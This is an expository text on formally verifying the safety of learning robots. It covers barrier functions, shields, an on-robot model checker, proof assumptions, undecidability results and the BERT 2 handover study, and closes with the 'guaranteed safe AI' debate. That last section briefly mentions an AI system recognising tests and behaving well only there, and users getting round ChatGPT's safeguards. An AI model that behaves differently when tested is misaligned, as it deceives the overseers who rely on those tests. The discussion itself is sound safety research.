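A barrier certificate for one controller is no longer valid once learning changes that controller. A verified control barrier function can be used to supervise a learning robot indefinitely, because it depends on how the robot moves and brakes and not on the learned weights.

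### Proofs that use what the robot measures

A shield is more cautious than necessary if the designer had to guess how well the brakes work. Suppose she isn't sure how much grip the floor gives and assumes braking of only 1 m/s². Our robot then needs 0.71 m of clearance to accelerate. If measurements later show that it always brakes at 2 m/s² or more, the shield can use that value and the clearance drops to 0.41 m. Nobody has to repeat the proof, because it used the symbol b for the braking rate instead of a fixed number. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on Fulton and Platzer's method to develop shields from proofs with such parameters.

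The shield can safely relax its limits in this way, but it may not be able to tighten them in time. Suppose the robot is 0.41 m from a wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s when it reaches a wet patch of floor, where it can brake at only 1 m/s². It now needs 0.5 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even if the shield reacts immediately. The shield has to be using the lower deceleration before the robot reaches the wet patch.

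Measurements can also make the guarantee probabilistic. If the value for the brakes is a statistical estimate that is right with 99 per cent probability, the safety proof holds with that probability too. Mitsch and colleagues make the same point about estimates of obstacles' speed.

### A model checker that runs on the robot

A robot can examine the surroundings it is in, instead of relying on a rule proved in advance for all surroundings. Chandler, Porr and colleagues built a model checker into the software of a small robot with a laser scanner and a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. An earlier project had used the model checker SPIN to plan for a simulated car. Each check took only about 20 milliseconds, but preparing the model and exchanging messages took about three seconds each time. Chandler and colleagues wrote their own small checker, which needs no preparation.

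When the scanner detects something ahead, the program builds a model of the immediate surroundings with only 15 states, which represent places the robot could reach by turning 90 degrees and driving straight. It then checks the claim that no safe sequence of moves leads to open space. If the claim is false, the counterexample is such a sequence, and the robot follows it. The program then discards the model and builds a new one at the next obstacle.

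Chandler and colleagues compared this planner with a controller that reacts to one obstacle at a time, running each 45 times from inside a cul-de-sac. The planner had no collisions and the reactive controller had three. This is only weak evidence that the planner collides less, because if both were equally likely to collide, the reactive controller would still have all three collisions about one time in eight. There is much stronger evidence that the planner took shorter paths out of the cul-de-sac. Across these runs and some longer ones, planning took at most 21.62 milliseconds, within the limit of 100, and the checker used at most 372 bytes of memory.

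They also informally prove two properties, assuming that the surroundings don't move and that sensor and motor errors are limited. The robot never gets caught alternating between left and right turns, and no obstacle enters a safe zone around the robot while it drives straight. The second proof requires the robot to watch a strip ahead that is as wide as the safe zone and at least as long as the distance the robot travels between two scans. In the experiments, the strip was narrower so that the robot could fit through narrow gaps, which means the second proof does not cover the robot as tested. That proof also has no separate term for the stopping distance, which matters less at lower speeds.

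This robot doesn't learn, but its checker uses the laser scan and not any weights, so a similar program could in principle supervise a learning robot. The clearance test would take the same few multiplications regardless of the learned controller's size, whereas verifying the controller itself gets harder as it grows. Manganaris and colleagues observe that robots increasingly rely on large neural networks, and that the complexity that makes these networks capable also limits how much confidence anyone can have in them. Amir and colleagues' verifier ran out of time on some questions about a network with just 32 hidden units.

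## What a proof about a model leaves open

The clearance test keeps a robot off the walls whatever it has learned, provided that its brakes work as the proof assumes. This condition suggests the objection that any proof of this kind is about a model of the robot, and so guarantees nothing about the robot itself.

Both premises are true. The Stirling robot drove in a curve where a model with two equal motors would have gone straight. But the conclusion also assumes that a result about a model applies only to things identical to it, which is false. The clearance proof covers any robot that brakes at 2 m/s² or more. A robot that brakes at 2.7 m/s² on lino and 2.2 m/s² on carpet doesn't match any model with one fixed braking rate, but the proof covers it on both floors. The model has to allow everything the robot does, which is a much weaker requirement than being identical to the robot. The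 proof therefore guarantees that this robot will not hit the wall, provided the assumptions hold for it.

The objection would also count against simulation, because a simulator computes runs of a model too. Even trials with the physical machine rest on assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. If other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, we may no longer be able to predict from that record how often the car will fail.

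### Testing the assumptions

Anyone who proves something has to write down the assumptions, which makes them easier to test. For a robot among fixed obstacles, there are only a few: the robot brakes at no less than a certain rate, accelerates at no more than another, and makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds; its range finder never overstates a distance; and the obstacles stay where they are.

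The engineer can test each of these separately. For the brakes, she might drive the robot at 1 m/s over the floors it will meet and stop it 59 times. If it decelerates at 2 m/s² or more every time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the share of such stops that fall short. That is too high for a safety device, so she would need many more stops. She could also leave a margin by assuming 2 m/s² if the brakes always reached at least 2.6 m/s² in her tests.

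Unlike a test of the whole robot, these results stay valid while the robot learns, because the brakes don't depend on the weights.

A simulation depends on similar assumptions, but they are scattered through its code and settings. Some may be default values that nobody chose for this robot.

### Where the objection still holds

Testing the listed assumptions doesn't help with one that is missing from the list. Suppose the brakes engage 0.03 seconds after the command, but the model has them act at once. In the earlier example, the shield stopped the robot 2 cm from the wall. With the delay, the robot travels another 3 cm at 1 m/s and hits the wall. The engineer's brake test might not reveal the delay if she measured only how quickly the robot slows once the brakes engage. The Rohrs counterexample also involved a lag that the designers had left out of their model.

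Sensors can also make the robot behave differently from the model. An infrared range finder may detect the wall behind a glass door instead of the glass, and the controller then correctly computes the clearance to the wall, although the door is closer. Rounding causes smaller errors of the same kind. A range finder that reports whole centimetres may round 40.6 cm up to 41, and the robot then accelerates although the proof requires more than 40.75 cm. Rounding every distance down would prevent this.

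The robot may also encounter conditions that the proof does not cover. A proof for obstacles that never move does not apply when a dog walks past, and one for people who move at up to 1 m/s does not apply to a running child.

Finally, the engineer may have proved the wrong property. If she defines "contact" as "a touch switch is closed", then G(no contact) is true of a robot that scrapes along a chair leg with a part that has no switch. Rerunning the model checker won't help, because the mistake is in her formula.

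### Questions that no single method can always answer

Even with a perfect model, we may not get an answer. If the model is finite, a model checker will eventually reach one, but there may be too many states for it to finish in practice. If the model contains exact real numbers or unbounded counters, the checker is not guaranteed to finish.

The best-known obstacle is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When we give D its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicted, so H is wrong about D.

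The same problem arises for robots. For any program P, one can build a robot that bumps into a wall, backs off, runs one step of P and repeats, parking for good if P stops. Its collisions end for good exactly if P stops, so a method that could decide FG(no contact) for every robot would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to FG(no weight changes) if the controller instead switches a weight between 0.8 and 0.9 at each step of P.

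This robot needs unlimited memory, which no real controller has. With limited memory, the model is finite again, and a model checker could in principle decide the question.

In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every saturated linear system, whether it is stable, even though the equations are simple. The state of such a system is a list of numbers. Each step replaces every number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, then cuts any result above 1 or below −1 back to that limit. A motor with a top speed is limited in much the same way. Stability here means that the numbers approach zero from every start.

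Their proof turns the system into a computer. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. We can store a tape with the symbols 3, 1 and 4 as the number 0.314. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 3 leaves 0.14, which removes the first symbol. Dividing by 10 and adding 0.7 then gives 0.714, which puts a 7 in its place. The range the number falls in identifies the first symbol, which determines the rule to apply. The actual encoding uses only even digits. This leaves gaps between the ranges for different symbols, so the formulas for neighbouring ranges can join up without a jump.

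With this encoding, the undecidability of the halting problem implies that no algorithm can always decide whether the system reaches zero from one given start. Stability concerns all starts, so Blondel and colleagues rely on Hooper's theorem that no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts from every possible tape and internal state.

Other systems are just as hard. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) is one of many such results, and its review of earlier work includes Moore's proof that a single particle moving through a suitable force field can simulate a Turing machine. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) extended the result on saturated systems to linear systems controlled by neural networks. These networks consist of units like those in the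 Turtlebot's network, and two such units are enough to limit a number to the range from −1 to 1.

### Why a particular robot can still have a proof

Blondel and colleagues also describe a search that finishes if and only if a saturated linear system is stable. It first uses a standard calculation to check that values starting close to zero shrink to zero. It then works out which states the system can reach after each step, from every possible start, and finishes once none of them touches a limit. From then on no value is cut back, so the first calculation applies to every start.

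For example, let y halve at each step, while x becomes half of x plus twice y. In the worst case both start at 1. The formula then gives 2.5, 1.5 and 1 for x in the first three steps, so x stays at its limit of 1, but in the fourth step it gives 0.75. After four steps neither x nor y is at a limit, wherever they started, and we have proved that both approach zero from every start.

If the system is unstable, the search never finishes, and no general formula gives a time after which we can safely give up. We could run a second search at the same time for a loop that never reaches zero. If every unstable system had such a loop, one of the two searches would always finish and tell us whether the system is stable. No method can do that for every system, so some unstable systems have no such loop. In a finite model, every failure to stabilise is a path into a loop.

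Undecidability therefore rules out a program that is right about every system, but it still allows a proof for one robot and one learning rule, such as the eight-touch argument for the simplified robot. In the same paper as the undecidability result, Korda gives a method that searches for Lyapunov functions and demonstrates it on examples with up to 50 state variables and networks of up to 30 layers. When the search fails, though, the engineer has learned nothing about whether the system is stable.

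Simulation is subject to the same limit. A program that judges a system by simulating a million runs is still a program, so for some systems it must give a wrong verdict or none.

These theorems are also easy to apply too widely. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, points out that a question may be undecidable for a large class of systems and decidable for a smaller class within it. Löfberg studied model predictive control, a common industrial method in which the controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first, and plans again. Stability was already known to be undecidable for a larger class that includes the closed loops of these controllers, but that did not prove it undecidable for the closed loops themselves. Löfberg had to show how such controllers can reproduce any saturated linear system, and found that planning one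 step ahead is enough.

Robots that learn by the ICO rule in ordinary arenas are a small class too, and the theorems above do not show whether their long-run behaviour is decidable. An engineer can also choose a system whose stability is decidable, such as a saturated linear system in which any two numbers influence each other with equal weight.

### Using the methods together

An engineer with a model checker, a simulator and a robot can use each to find mistakes in the others. If she replays a counterexample from the model checker in the simulator and the simulated robot doesn't collide, the counterexample may be spurious, or the simulator may lack something the real robot can do. To find out which, she can look for the step where the two runs first differ.

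This comparison works only if both programs contain the same controller, and writing the two by hand can easily produce different ones. In *RoboStar technology*, Cavalcanti, Barnett and colleagues have the engineer draw the controller as a diagram of states and transitions. Their software uses the diagram to generate a mathematical model for the model checker and a matching model for the simulation. If the simulated robot then misbehaves, the engineer knows the fault is in her design and not in the simulation code.

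In the design, the robot reacts the instant an obstacle appears, but the simulation checks for obstacles once per cycle. Cavalcanti and colleagues note that the design and the simulation match only if nothing happens between cycles. At 0.45 metres per second, a range finder passes a 3 cm table leg in about 0.07 seconds, so a robot that checks every 0.1 seconds may miss it.

They also advise against starting with a proof when a few simulated runs might refute the property. They plan to convert simulation tests into tests of the physical robot. A test that passes in simulation but fails on the robot would then point to a difference between the two.

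The engineer can test an abstraction more directly against the robot's logs. She translates each record of sensor readings and weights into an abstract state, then checks whether the abstraction allows the step to the next one. With the six-state model, a collision at weight 2 would show that the home contains something the model lacks, such as the glass door. A log without mismatches is weaker evidence that the abstraction is accurate, because the robot may not have encountered the door yet.

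A monitor, such as Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, makes this comparison while the robot is working. Suppose the proof assumes braking at 2 m/s² and the robot brakes fully from 1 m/s. After 0.1 seconds, it should be moving at no more than 0.8 m/s. If it is moving at 0.9 m/s, the assumption is false on this floor, and the monitor can report this and make the robot drive more slowly from then on.

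However, the monitor may report a broken assumption too late for the robot to avoid the wall ahead, and its reports are only as accurate as its sensors. If the wheels lock on a wet floor, a sensor on the wheels shows a speed of zero while the robot slides. Some assumptions can also be false without any monitor being able to detect it. For example, a proof that learning succeeds may assume that the robot keeps meeting walls. This is a liveness property, so no finite amount of driving can show that it is false.

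### Three methods, one robot

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compares model checking, simulation and physical trials on BERT 2, a robot that hands objects to people. BERT 2 does not learn, but the comparison shows in detail how the methods can disagree. The robot grasps an object, holds it out, and lets go once its sensors detect that the person is looking, is pulling on the object and has a hand in the right place. The target was for at least 95 per cent of handovers to succeed, or 60 per cent for research use.

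The first formal model gave a success rate of almost 100 per cent. In simulation, which ran the robot's real control code, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the simulated robot kept dropping the object, a possibility the formal model didn't include. But drops were too frequent in the simulation, since the real gripper failed in only 3 of 100 attempts. Some of the simulator's physical properties were still set to default or placeholder values.

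Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. From videos and logs, Webster and colleagues traced the twelve failures to two dropped objects, seven pulls that the pressure sensor missed, and three cases in which the robot lost track of where the object was. They adjusted the simulator until its failures were about as common, and 439 of 500 new runs succeeded, or 87.8 per cent. The formal model took several corrections:

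| Change to the formal model | Computed success rate |
|---|---|
| None (guessed sensor reliability) | 99.9995% |
| Sensor failure rates from the trials | 99.9995% |
| One reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Dropped objects added | 88.2% |
| Software crash added | 88.0% |

The measured failure rates at first made almost no difference to the model's results, because the model let each sensor try again until it gave the right reading. The 7 per cent measured in the trials was the share of whole handovers that failed because of the pressure sensor, not the share of single readings that failed.

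The three final figures of 88.0, 87.8 and 88.0 per cent are not independent, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. The formal model's result is now the product of four success rates, 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998, and the first three come from the same trials that it is supposed to match, so a product far from 88 per cent would have been surprising. The trials are the best evidence that the robot misses the 95 per cent target. If we treat the trials as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 94 per cent.

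The comparison was more useful for exposing mistakes. One was a control software crash that occurred once in the 500 simulated runs and never in the trials. A fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has about an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 trials.

One property was also stated wrongly. The robot was supposed to hand over the object whenever the person was ready. It passed this check in all 446 simulated cases, but in only 88 of 98 on the physical robot. The program that checked the simulation used the sensor readings to determine whether the person was ready, so it could not detect a sensor error.

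The robot also broke a speed limit in 20 of 98 trials. The formal model contained no speeds, so model checking could not have found this. Webster and colleagues had to use the robot's own sensors to check speeds and distances in the trials, and they recommend independent sensors for real use.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers also disagree about whether formal guarantees can be extended to advanced AI systems in general. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that they can and should be. Their "guaranteed safe AI" needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification within the world model. They consider testing alone inadequate for dangerous systems, partly because a system might recognise a test and behave well only there.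 Testing can also miss faults. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. In 2026, Manganaris and colleagues still called formal methods a promising approach for learned robot controllers.

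The case against is mostly about the world model. Five assumptions may be enough for a robot among fixed obstacles, but a system that advises millions of people affects the world through what they do next, and nobody has equations for that. "Harm" is also much harder to define than contact with a wall, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest world models that allow for more than can happen, or several models weighted by probability, and they would accept a bound on the probability of harm in place of a full proof. But allowing for too much will rule out useful actions, and several models don't help if they all omit the same thing. Undecidability matters less here, because developers could be required to supply a proof for their own system, and checking a finished proof is a routine computation. The disagreement is mainly about whether anyone can write a world model accurate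 enough to rely on and small enough to verify. This seems much more likely for a system that controls a few valves in a chemical plant than for one that can send messages to anyone.
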